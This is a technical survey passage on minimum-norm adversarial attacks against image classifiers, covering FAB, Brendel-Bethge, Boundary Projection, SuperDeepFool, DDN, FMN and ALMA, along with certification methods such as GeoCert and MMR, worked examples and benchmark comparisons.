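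The single estimate is useful only if the gradient doesn't change too much between the picture and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues measured this change on one CIFAR-100 and one ImageNet network, within the attacks' size limits. It was very small in random directions but larger in the direction of the gradient, where small changes accumulated. FAB recomputes its hyperplane at every step, so it depends less on the gradient staying nearly constant.

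MALT with APGD gave slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on eight of nine networks and tied on the other. The difference was at most 0.07 points on the four CIFAR-100 networks and 0.02 to 0.06 points on the five ImageNet networks, or one to three pictures out of 5,000. The larger benefit was speed, as MALT ran about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. It needs at most 1,900 passes per picture, compared with AutoAttack's 9,727.

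Melamed and colleagues also report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, so on these networks FAB and Square Attack added no successes beyond those APGD could achieve with better targets. But all nine networks came from the RobustBench leaderboard, which restricts the gradients and randomness of its entries. The tests didn't include MNIST, where Square Attack had been the strongest attack in AutoAttack, or networks like those of Xiao and colleagues, on which APGD's result was far from the best.

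FAB can also use MALT's targets. On the ImageNet network Swin-L, this combination left 60.64% robust accuracy, compared with 59.84% for MALT with APGD and 59.90% for AutoAttack. Even with better targets, FAB was the weakest of the three attacks in this test, although the test measured success at a single size limit, 4/255, and not the length of the perturbations.

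## Later attacks that follow the boundary or adapt the perturbation size

Testing attacks at a single size limit doesn't show which one finds the smallest perturbations. Several attacks published from late 2018 on search for the smallest perturbation directly. Like FAB, they need only scores and gradients, and they don't keep their steps inside a linear region. They differ mainly in where they start and in the small problem they solve at each step.

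### A projection that several attacks share

Let $x$ be the original picture, $y$ a point on the decision boundary, and $w$ the gradient of the margin at $y$. The plane through $y$ perpendicular to $w$ approximates the boundary near $y$. If we ignore the box constraint, the point of this plane closest to $x$ in the $l_2$ norm is

$$T(y) = x + \frac{\langle w,\, y-x \rangle}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

In a ReLU network, $T(y)$ is the exact solution of the region program if it lies in the same linear region as $y$. Otherwise it is a guess, and attacks differ in how far they move towards it. FAB gives $T(y)$ a weight of at most 0.1. The next three attacks also use $T(y)$. The first two limit the move towards it in other ways, and the third moves all the way there.

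In the two-unit example, $x$ is $(0,1)$ and one boundary point is $y = (2, -0.33)$, at distance 2.40 from $x$. Only unit 1 is on at $y$, so the plane is the line $z_1 = 2$ and $T(y) = (2,1)$, at distance 2. The step shortens the perturbation but enters the region where both units are on. The boundary has a different slope in that region, so the attack needs a new gradient.

### Brendel and colleagues: starting from a misclassified picture

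Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start far from the original picture. They take the nearest sample that the network classifies differently and run a binary search of up to ten steps between it and $x$ to find the boundary. Their attack, often called the Brendel-Bethge attack (BB), then follows the boundary towards $x$. At each point $y$, it solves

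$$\min_{\delta} \|x-y-\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \nabla m(y), \delta\rangle = -m(y), \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r, \quad y+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $m$ is the smallest margin over all rival classes. The equation puts the next point on the linearised boundary. The limit $r$ defines a trust region, an area around $y$ in which the attack relies on the linear approximation. Without this limit, the solution would be FAB's projection of the original picture. Brendel and colleagues derived fast solvers for the $l_0$, $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ versions, where $l_0$ counts the changed pixels, because general-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable.

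The 2019 paper prints the equation with $+m(y)$ on the right, which is a sign error. At $(2,1)$ in the example, where the margin is $-1$, the printed equation would bring the predicted margin to $-2$, deeper into the misclassified area. The correct equation brings it to 0.

Suppose the attack starts from a misclassified sample at $(3,-1)$. The binary search ends at $(2,-0.33)$. If $r$ is large enough, the first step leads to $(2,1)$ and the second to $(1.647, 1.412)$, which is the overall minimum, at distance 1.698. A smaller $r$ would only require more steps.

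Brendel and colleagues tested six networks on 1,000 pictures each and tuned every attack separately for each picture. They didn't include FAB among the baselines. The table shows their untargeted results, with robust accuracy for $l_\infty$ and the median perturbation length for $l_2$. The size limits for $l_\infty$ differed between networks. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Network | $l_\infty$: PGD | $l_\infty$: BB | $l_2$: Carlini-Wagner | $l_2$: DDN | $l_2$: BB |
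|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $l_\infty$-trained (Mądry) | 60.1% | 49.1% | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 76.5% | 69.5% | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 32.1% | 31.2% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$-trained (Mądry) | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet pictures, logit pairing | 53.3% | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 37.0% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

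BB's largest $l_2$ gain was on the MNIST network where older attacks had already given misleading results in the 2019 comparison with LRA. On the distillation and CIFAR-10 networks, the attacks performed almost equally. In $l_1$, BB's median perturbation on the same MNIST network was about a fifth as long as that of EAD, the penalty method for that norm.

The BB attack usually came close to its final $l_2$ result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. BB was also easy to tune, since changing its trust region by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened the results by less than 15%, whereas changing Carlini-Wagner's learning rate by a factor of 10 worsened its results by almost 50%. Reducing five runs and eight settings to one of each had a larger effect on BB, lowering its performance by 15% to 19%, about as much as it lowered that of PGD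 and Carlini-Wagner.

### Boundary Projection: a smaller step along the boundary

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, start at the original picture. The first stage of their attack, Boundary Projection (BP), follows the gradient in steps of growing length until the decision changes. The second stage shortens the perturbation. If the current point $y$ is misclassified, BP chooses a new length $\epsilon = \gamma\|y-x\|_2$, with $\gamma<1$, and moves to

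$$z = T(y) + \sqrt{\max\left(0,\; \epsilon^2-\|T(y)-x\|_2^2\right)}\;\frac{y-T(y)}{\|y-T(y)\|_2}.$$

This is the point on the plane nearest to $y$ whose perturbation has the required length. If no point on the plane has a perturbation that short, BP moves to $T(y)$ itself. In the two-unit example with $\gamma = 0.9$, a step from $(2,-0.33)$ ends at $(2, 0.18)$, a little over a third of the way to $T(y)$ and at distance 2.16 from the original input.

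If $y$ isn't misclassified, BP allows a longer perturbation and moves in the direction that lowers the original class's probability:

$$z = y - s\,\hat g, \qquad \|z-x\|_2 = \frac{\|y-x\|_2}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the gradient of the original class's log-probability, scaled to length 1, and the second equation determines $s$. The factor $\gamma$ approaches 1 during the run, so the changes in length become smaller. BP also uses $\hat g$ instead of the margin's gradient to define its plane. This gives the same plane when there are two classes, but with more classes $\hat g$ combines the margin gradients of all rivals, weighted by their probabilities, so the plane only approximates the boundary with any single rival.

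Zhang and colleagues required each pixel value to be one of 256 levels, as in an ordinary image file. This matters for very short perturbations. In a 299 by 299 colour image, a perturbation of $l_2$ length 0.28 can change only about 5,100 of the 268,203 values by one level each. BP therefore rounds after every step and adjusts the step to compensate.

Their main comparison used one ordinarily trained network per dataset, with a budget of 20 or 100 gradient computations. It didn't include FAB. The table gives the average $l_2$ length of successful perturbations after rounding, with the success rate in brackets.

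| Attack | Gradients | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 × 20 | 1.94 (100%) | 0.56 (99%) | 1.70 (100%) |
| DDN | 20 | 1.40 (82%) | 0.63 (100%) | 1.18 (99%) |
| DDN | 100 | 1.41 (100%) | 0.21 (100%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| BP | 20 | 1.45 (100%) | 0.49 (97%) | 0.35 (100%) |
| BP | 100 | 1.37 (100%) | 0.30 (97%) | 0.28 (100%) |

BP did best on ImageNet, where its average perturbation with 20 gradients was shorter than DDN's with 100. On CIFAR-10, DDN was better with the larger budget and never failed.

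Rounding explains part of BP's lead. When BP rounded only at the end, its average on ImageNet was 1.43 with 100 gradients. Plain rounding after every step reduced this to 0.32, and the adjusted steps reduced it to 0.28. DDN also rounds after every step, so the fairest comparison is probably BP's 0.32 against DDN's 0.43. Carlini-Wagner ran without rounding during the search and without the thousands of iterations it normally uses.

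### SuperDeepFool: correcting DeepFool's direction

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, even if the perturbation isn't perpendicular to the boundary there. If the boundary is smooth, the shortest $l_2$ perturbation must be perpendicular to it, since otherwise a small move along the boundary would bring the point closer to $x$. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, use this condition to improve the attack. SuperDeepFool (SDF) alternates between two operations:

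$$y \leftarrow y-\frac{m(y)}{\|\nabla m(y)\|_2^2}\nabla m(y) \quad \text{(repeat until the decision changes)}, \qquad y \leftarrow T(y).$$

The first step is DeepFool's usual one. The second makes the perturbation parallel to the gradient the attack has just computed. SDF stops if the new point is still misclassified, and otherwise runs DeepFool again from there. SDF has no trust region, so it moves all the way to $T(y)$ and relies on DeepFool to correct any error.

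On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient was 0.14 for DeepFool and 0.72 for SDF, where 1 would mean they were parallel. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection gave a median perturbation of 0.10, compared with 0.13 for alternating single steps and 0.15 for DeepFool alone.

The main experiments included FAB. Each cell below gives the median $l_2$ length of the perturbations, then the average number of gradient computations. IBP (interval bound propagation) is a training method that provides provable robustness.

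| Network | DeepFool | FAB | ALMA | FMN | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IBP | 5.31; 43 | 3.34; 10,000 | 1.26; 1,000 | 1.34; 1,000 | 1.37; 52 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.26; 14 | 0.11; 100 | 0.10; 100 | 0.11; 100 | 0.09; 25 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.31; 23 | 0.10; 900 | 0.10; 100 | 0.10; 1,000 | 0.09; 37 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36; 34 | 0.81; 900 | 0.85; 100 | 0.82; 1,000 | 0.80; 49 |

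SDF's main advantage was its speed. On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, its median perturbations were only 0.01 or 0.02 smaller than FAB's, and rounding to two decimals makes these differences uncertain. FAB's gradient count for CIFAR-10 looks too low, because the MNIST row has ten gradients per iteration and the CIFAR-10 row has only one. On the MNIST network, FMN's median perturbation was slightly smaller than SDF's, but FMN failed on 11% of the images.

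Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also replaced the targeted APGD in AutoAttack with SDF for $l_2$ perturbations of size 0.5. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this reduced gradient computations by 23% to 65%. Robust accuracy was lower on four networks, unchanged on one and 0.8 points higher on one.

The perpendicularity condition doesn't guarantee a minimum. In the two-unit example, SDF starts at $(0,1)$ and ends at or just past $(0,4)$. The perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there but much longer than the shortest one. The condition can also fail at the true minimum for a ReLU network, whose boundary consists of flat pieces, because the nearest point may be a corner where two pieces meet.

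### DDN: a radius that grows and shrinks

Carlini-Wagner's attack needs a suitable penalty weight for each picture. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best weight on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of more than 65,000. Their attack, DDN, has no penalty. It fixes the perturbation's length at every step and uses the gradient only to choose a direction:

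$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the last point was misclassified}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1}+\alpha\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad x_k = \mathrm{clip}\left(x+\epsilon_k\frac{\delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}\right).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The attack starts with $\epsilon_0 = 1$ and uses $\gamma = 0.05$, so 100 consecutive reductions shrink the radius to about 0.006, small enough to find a change of one grey level in a single pixel.

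In the two-unit example, DDN first moves straight up from $(0,1)$, and the radius grows by 5% per iteration until it passes 3 at iteration 23, reaching 3.07. The radius then alternately shrinks and grows by 5%. Each pair of changes multiplies it by $0.95 \times 1.05 = 0.9975$, so the successful perturbations slowly get shorter, reaching a length of 3.003 by iteration 41.

Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets. With 100 iterations, DDN's average perturbation size was 1.456 on MNIST, compared with 1.396 for a Carlini-Wagner attack that used about 54,000 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10, DDN's average was slightly smaller than Carlini-Wagner's, at 0.150 compared with 0.154. On ImageNet, DDN reached an average of 0.383 in under 10 minutes, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours to reach 0.469. DeepFool's median perturbation on ImageNet was smaller than DDN's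 (0.266 compared with 0.323), but it failed on 1.5% of the images.

When the loss gradient is tiny, DDN can still get a direction by normalising it, but not if computer arithmetic has rounded it to zero. The attack is also specific to $l_2$.

### FMN: estimating the radius from the margin

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended DDN to $l_0$, $l_1$ and $l_\infty$. Their attack, FMN, uses the margin $m$ instead of the cross-entropy loss. Until it finds a misclassified point, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the same formula as DeepFool. The radius for the next step is

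$$\epsilon_k = \begin{cases}\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\dfrac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_q} & \text{if no attempt has succeeded yet}\\[2ex] (1+\gamma_k)\,\epsilon_{k-1} & \text{if only an earlier attempt succeeded}\\[1ex] \min\left((1-\gamma_k)\,\epsilon_{k-1},\; \|\delta^*\|_p\right) & \text{if the last point was misclassified,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta^*$ is the shortest successful perturbation so far. FMN then lowers the margin and projects the result:

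$$\delta_k = \Pi_{\epsilon_k}\left(\delta_{k-1}-\alpha_k\frac{\nabla m}{\|\nabla m\|_2}\right).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon_k}$ leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is already within the radius, whereas DDN always rescales it to exactly that radius. After the projection, the attack clips the pixels. Both $\gamma_k$ and $\alpha_k$ decrease during the run, which dampens the oscillation around the boundary.

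In the two-unit example, one gradient is enough to set the radius to 3, while DDN needs 23 iterations to exceed that value. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't affect FMN in exact arithmetic, because the constant cancels in both formulas.

The main comparison used seven networks and 1,000 images per dataset. Each cell gives the median untargeted perturbation size for FAB, BB and FMN, in that order.

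| Network | $l_1$ | $l_2$ | $l_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 6.60 / 6.26 / 5.57 | 1.45 / 1.43 / 1.41 | 0.138 / 0.138 / 0.134 |
| MNIST, $l_\infty$-trained (Mądry) | 3.08 / 5.81 / 2.95 | 1.36 / 1.34 / 1.23 | 0.337 / 0.330 / 0.339 |
| MNIST, $l_2$-trained with DDN | 14.23 / 13.16 / 12.04 | 2.62 / 2.61 / 2.50 | 0.233 / 0.227 / 0.226 |
| MNIST, IBP | 109.4 / 5.44 / 1.96 | 2.97 / 1.61 / 0.94 | 0.421 / 0.402 / 0.404 |
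| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$-trained (Mądry) | 4.79 / 3.75 / 3.04 | 0.66 / 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.033 / 0.032 / 0.032 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$-trained with extra data | 5.17 / 4.29 / 3.43 | 0.72 / 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.043 / 0.041 / 0.040 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$-trained with DDN | 8.79 / 8.62 / 8.26 | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.025 / 0.024 / 0.024 |

FMN found a smaller median perturbation than FAB in 20 of the 21 comparisons. Apart from the IBP network, the difference was 3% to 10% in $l_2$ and 4% to 37% in $l_1$. FAB did poorly on the IBP network, as it did on such a network in the SuperDeepFool experiments. DDN, which Pintor and colleagues tested only in $l_2$, had the smallest median there, 0.79.

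These medians took more computation than the nominal budget of 1,000 queries, because Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per picture, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. When they repeated the comparison with a single setting for the whole dataset, FMN did better than the other attacks in many more cases. FAB's $l_1$ median on Mądry's MNIST network rose from 3.08 to 225.7, while FMN's rose from 2.95 to 4.18. This shows how badly FAB can do with an unsuitable setting, but Croce and Hein had obtained much better $l_1$ results with it on the same network using 100 starts.

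The budget counted only forward passes, so it left out the separate gradient that FAB computes for each class. These gradients affect the running time. On the first CIFAR-10 network, an $l_2$ query took an average of 84 milliseconds for FAB and 25 for FMN.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, using one limit on perturbation size per norm. FMN's success rate was higher in five of the six tests, by 4.1 to 9.4 percentage points, and equal in the other.

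### Attacks that adjust a multiplier

An attacker can also keep the penalty method but change the weight during the run. We multiply the margin by a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and add it to half the squared length of the perturbation:

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\, m(x+\delta).$$

A primal-dual method lowers this expression by changing $\delta$ and raises it by changing $\lambda$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta-\eta\left(\delta+\lambda\nabla m(x+\delta)\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda+\tau\, m(x+\delta)\right).$$

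In primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), $\lambda$ grows while the margin is positive, which pushes the input towards the boundary. Once the decision has changed, the margin is negative, so $\lambda$ falls and the perturbation can become shorter. PDPGD, the proximal version, handles norms that aren't smooth. It takes the gradient step on the margin term alone and then applies a separate shrinking operation for the norm. For $l_1$, this operation reduces every pixel change by a fixed amount and sets the smallest changes to zero.

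In the two-unit example, suppose we find the best $\delta$ in the home region for each $\lambda$ before updating $\lambda$ with $\tau = 0.5$. The best perturbation is $(0,\lambda)$, and the margin is $3-\lambda$. The multiplier starts at 0, rises to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, and approaches 3. A single run therefore finds the right multiplier for the solution at $(0,4)$. But the right multiplier for the overall minimum is $7/17$, or about 0.41, so adapting the multiplier doesn't lead the search there.

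*Augmented Lagrangian* methods add a quadratic term to make this process more stable. A standard form is

$$\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2+\frac{1}{2\rho}\left(\max(0,\lambda+\rho\,m(x+\delta))^2-\lambda^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ controls the strength of the quadratic term. Ordinarily, we would minimise this expression over $\delta$ almost completely before each update of $\lambda$. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the ordinary method is too inefficient for adversarial attacks, and introduces ALMA, a faster version. ALMA updates the perturbation and the multiplier together, smooths the multiplier with a moving average and adapts the learning rate to the chosen distance. It supports $l_1$, $l_2$ and several measures of perceived difference between images, such as SSIM (structural similarity).

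ALMA still needs enough iterations to find small perturbations. In the SuperDeepFool experiment on the IBP network, ALMA's median perturbation was four times as long with 100 iterations as with 1,000.

### How the starting point affects the result

Without random restarts, BP, SDF, DDN, FMN and the primal-dual methods all approach $(0,4)$ and miss the nearer boundary if they start from $(0,1)$ in the two-unit example. The gradient there has no component along $z_1$, and none of their update rules creates one, even though they use different step sizes, radii and penalties.

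BB avoids this problem by starting from $(3,-1)$, where unit 1 is already on. FMN can also avoid it by starting from a misclassified input and searching for the boundary with ten steps of binary search. Pintor and colleagues used both kinds of start in their main comparison.

A misclassified starting point can also be on the wrong side. From $(-1,5)$, the binary search reaches the boundary at $(-0.75,4)$, and BB then moves to $(0,4)$. In this example, the result depends on whether the starting point lies to the right of the line from $x$ through $(1,4)$. Trying starting points from several classes improves the chance of covering both sides.

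This approach has an advantage over FAB's random restarts, which would almost never turn on unit 1 if the example had hundreds of irrelevant inputs. A misclassified picture must differ from $x$ in at least one of the two relevant inputs, because the others can't change the decision. The projection $T$ then removes any differences in the irrelevant inputs.

The starting picture may partly explain why the two papers report different results for BB. On Mądry's MNIST network, its median $l_2$ perturbation was 1.15 in the original experiments, which started from the nearest differently classified sample, and 1.34 in the later comparison with FMN, which started from randomly chosen ones. The later test also used fewer repetitions, which may also have contributed to the difference.

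### What these attacks took from linear regions

Several of these methods developed from work other than rLR-QP and LRA, although their formulas are similar. Brendel and colleagues based their attack on an earlier one that followed the boundary using only a classifier's decisions. Their starting procedure resembles LRA's, and Rauber worked on both attacks, but they don't present their attack as an extension of the region search. BP adapts methods for optimisation on curved surfaces, and SDF extends DeepFool, which is older than the region attacks. DDN and the multiplier methods developed from projected-gradient and penalty methods.

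FMN has the clearest connection, since Pintor and colleagues say they built on FAB, BB and DDN. Like FAB, it estimates the distance to a linearised boundary, as DeepFool had done in 2015. None of these attacks uses the inequalities that define a linear region, so unlike LRA's dual solver, none can prove that a region contains no shorter perturbation.

### Refinements since 2023

Recent work on FMN has mostly changed its components. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) tunes the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule for each network, but keeps the rule for the radius. *HO-FMN* (2024) continues this approach and starts with an infinite radius, so that the perturbation is unconstrained at first.

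In 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a limit on the change to each pixel value. An $l_1$ attack can otherwise put most of its perturbation into a few pixels. They replaced FMN's projection with one that respects the current $l_1$ radius, the new cap and the box together. For a proposed perturbation $v$, it returns

$$z_i = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{sign}(v_i)\max(|v_i|-\lambda,0),\; \ell_i,\; u_i\right),$$

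where $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest changes allowed for value $i$. If the perturbation exceeds the radius even after clipping, a one-dimensional search finds the $\lambda$ that brings it to the required size. For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the radius be 0.5, with no pixel close to the limits of the box. The ordinary projection gives $(0.4, 0.1, 0)$, while a cap of 0.25 gives $(0.25, 0.225, 0.025)$.

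Shirian and colleagues tested the capped FMN on six networks with ordinary training for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. With caps between 2/255 and 16/255, it kept 96% to 99% of its original success rate at a fixed $l_1$ limit. Across the three attacks they studied, enforcing the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished perturbation. The cap's effect varied more across adversarially trained networks. The method is meant for studying existing attacks rather than finding shorter perturbations.

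Scionis and colleagues also kept the existing minimum-norm attacks but combined them. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly assigns queries to whichever attack offers the largest improvement per additional query. Some attacks receive only 100 to 200 queries because longer runs rarely shorten their perturbations.

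## Judging how close a result is to the minimum, and choosing an attack

An evaluator also needs a proven lower bound to find out how far an attack's result can be from the minimum. The linear regions that rLR-QP and LRA search can provide such bounds. On large networks these bounds are usually too weak to be useful, so researchers compare an attack's results with the best results from many other attacks.

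### What a single region proves

Let $d_B$ be the distance from a picture $x$ to the nearest face of its linear region, and $d_D$ the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane of the region's affine function. Croce and colleagues proved in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that no perturbation shorter than

$$r = \min(d_B,\, d_D)$$

changes the decision. If $d_D$ is the smaller of the two, it is also the exact minimum. Both distances come from the formula for the distance to a hyperplane, so the proof needs no solver.

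In the two-unit example, $d_B = 1$ and $d_D = 3$, so the certified radius is 1. DeepFool's perturbation of length 3 gives the upper bound.

The box constraint can raise the lower bound, because the nearest point on a face may have pixel values outside the allowed range. It raised the bounds by 20% on average in experiments by Croce and colleagues. The box-constrained distance has no closed formula, but it is never shorter than the plain distance. An evaluator can therefore sort the faces by plain distance, compute the constrained distances in that order, and stop once the smallest constrained distance found so far is below the next plain distance.

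### Expanding regions in order of distance

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) extended the proof from one region to many. Its algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a queue of faces ordered by distance from $x$. It repeatedly removes the nearest face and adds the faces of the region behind it. It also adds the pieces of the decision boundary inside each region it reaches. When the nearest item in the queue is a piece of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact minimum.

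In the two-unit example, the queue starts with two faces at distance 1 and the home region's decision boundary at distance 3. GeoCert then proceeds as follows:

| Step | Nearest item in the queue | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face $z_1 = 1$, above $z_2 = 0$ | 1 | Opens the region with both units on; adds a face at 1.414 and a decision boundary at 1.698 |
| 2 | Face $z_2 = 0$, left of $z_1 = 1$ | 1 | Opens the region with both units off; adds a face at 1.414 |
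| 3 | Face $z_2 = 0$, right of $z_1 = 1$ | 1.414 | Opens the region with only unit 1 on; adds a decision boundary at 2.236 |
| 4 | Face $z_1 = 1$, below $z_2 = 0$ | 1.414 | Both neighbouring regions are already open |
| 5 | Decision boundary $4z_1 + z_2 = 8$ | 1.698 | Stops with the exact minimum |

GeoCert's answer is exact because the straight line from $x$ to the nearest adversarial example crosses only faces that are no farther away than that example. GeoCert opens the regions behind all of those faces before it accepts a more distant piece of the decision boundary. In this example it had to open all four regions. If the network had a third unit that switched at $z_1 = -5$, GeoCert would never open the region beyond that face, because the face is 5 away, farther than the nearest adversarial example.

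GeoCert also avoids the problem that kept Croce and Hein from checking every neighbour of a region's solution. Jordan and colleagues proved that, for all but a negligible set of weights, crossing a face switches exactly one ReLU, and the algorithm reaches regions that meet at a corner through a series of these crossings. The number of regions closer than the minimum can still grow exponentially.

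GeoCert normally has to solve a convex program for each new face, linear for $l_\infty$ or quadratic for $l_2$, and a region can have as many faces as the network has ReLUs. A successful attack reduces this work, and a stronger attack makes the proof faster still. If the attack has found a perturbation of length $U$, GeoCert can ignore any face farther away than $U$, and a quick check of the face's hyperplane is often enough to rule it out. It can also ignore every ReLU that provably keeps its state within that distance.

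The distance to the latest face is a valid lower bound at every step, so an evaluator who stops after step 3 has still proved that the minimum is at least 1.414. A mixed-integer solver can test any perturbation size, but Jordan and colleagues point out that the standard method can't reuse computation from one size to the next. They report that GeoCert gave tighter lower bounds than earlier methods within a moderate time limit.

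Croce and colleagues had sketched a similar search that stopped after at most five neighbouring regions. On a network with 1,024 hidden units for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, it raised the average lower bound from 0.30 to 0.41. Wong and Kolter's proof method gave 0.50.

### Training a network to have larger regions

Because small linear regions make these proofs weak, Croce and colleagues changed the training. Their maximum margin regulariser (MMR) adds a penalty for each training picture:

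$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \phi\left(\frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\right) + \phi\left(\frac{\bar d_D(x)}{\gamma_D}\right), \qquad \phi(t) = \max(0,\, 1-t).$$

Here $\bar d_D$ is the distance to the decision hyperplane, made negative if the network misclassifies the picture, and $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ are the distances beyond which the penalty disappears. With both set to 2, the input in the two-unit example has a penalty of 0.5, all of it from the nearby faces. Training would push these faces away but not the decision hyperplane. In practice, the penalty covers several of the nearest faces, which speeds up training.

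The table gives the share of test images for which the single-region test proved the exact minimal $l_2$ perturbation. All the networks had 1,024 hidden units.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Ordinary training | MMR training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1 | 1.12% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 0.14% | 94.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.02% | 0.20% |
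| MNIST | 10 | 0.02% | 0.06% |

(For the first network, Croce and colleagues report 99.97% in one place, but their count of 12,596 out of 12,630 images gives 99.7%.) On convolutional networks, the test almost never succeeded, even after MMR training, with a best result of 0.09%.

The traffic-sign network is a rare case where an attack could be compared with thousands of exact minima. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation was at least 10% longer than the minimum for 2,330 pictures and at least 20% longer for 1,145 (about 9% of the test set). In the worst case it was 235% longer. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the region method took 1,701 seconds to compute its lower bounds and exact solutions.

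These pictures are easy in that the network is affine between each one and its nearest adversarial example, so DeepFool's first step leads straight to the minimum if the box constraint doesn't interfere. An attack that fails on them has a problem with its optimisation, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a network where units switch along the way.

### Where exact methods stop

Proofs and attacks together give a range for robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues calculated this range for five versions of a convolutional MNIST network with about 4,800 ReLUs. They used $l_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.1 and ran a mixed-integer solver for up to 120 seconds per image. The proven values combine the solver's results with those of Wong and Kolter's method.

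| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy: proven minimum | Robust accuracy: maximum after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| MMR | 98.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 98.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The network that received only adversarial training resisted the attacks, but the solvers could prove nothing about it. They found exact answers for the networks trained in other ways, although these had the same number of units. In a separate test, the solver spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 pictures with an ordinarily trained network, so it reached the time limit on nearly every picture. With the MMR-trained versions, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the pictures.

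The number of ReLUs alone therefore doesn't determine whether exact methods are practical. Tjeng and colleagues had handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs in a small $l_\infty$ ball, where most units couldn't switch. But Croce and colleagues abandoned mixed-integer programming for $l_2$ perturbations because it almost always reached the time limit, and their smallest network had 1,024 units. Exact minimal $l_2$ perturbations on ordinary networks were available mainly for networks with dozens of units, such as those Croce and Hein had used to check rLR-QP.

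Training a network so that its robustness is easier to prove can also make it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack was 73.0% after adversarial training and 64.6% after MMR and adversarial training combined. Without training for easier proofs, the range between the lower bound and the attack's result can be too wide to help. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average lower bound on the minimal $l_2$ perturbation was 0.04 and the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation was 0.42, so the true average could lie anywhere in a roughly tenfold range.

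### The best result of many attacks

When a proof isn't available, an evaluator can run many attacks on each picture and keep the shortest perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this with 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. Fixed-budget attacks had to split these passes among ten size limits, chosen by repeated doubling or halving followed by a binary search.

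The shortest perturbations define the frontier, which is the lowest robust accuracy that the pool of attacks achieves at each size. To score an attack, we compare its curve with this frontier. Let $\rho_0$ be the accuracy without an attack, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the size at which the frontier reaches zero. Let $A$ be the area under the attack's curve from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^*$ the area under the frontier. The optimality index is

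$$\xi = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

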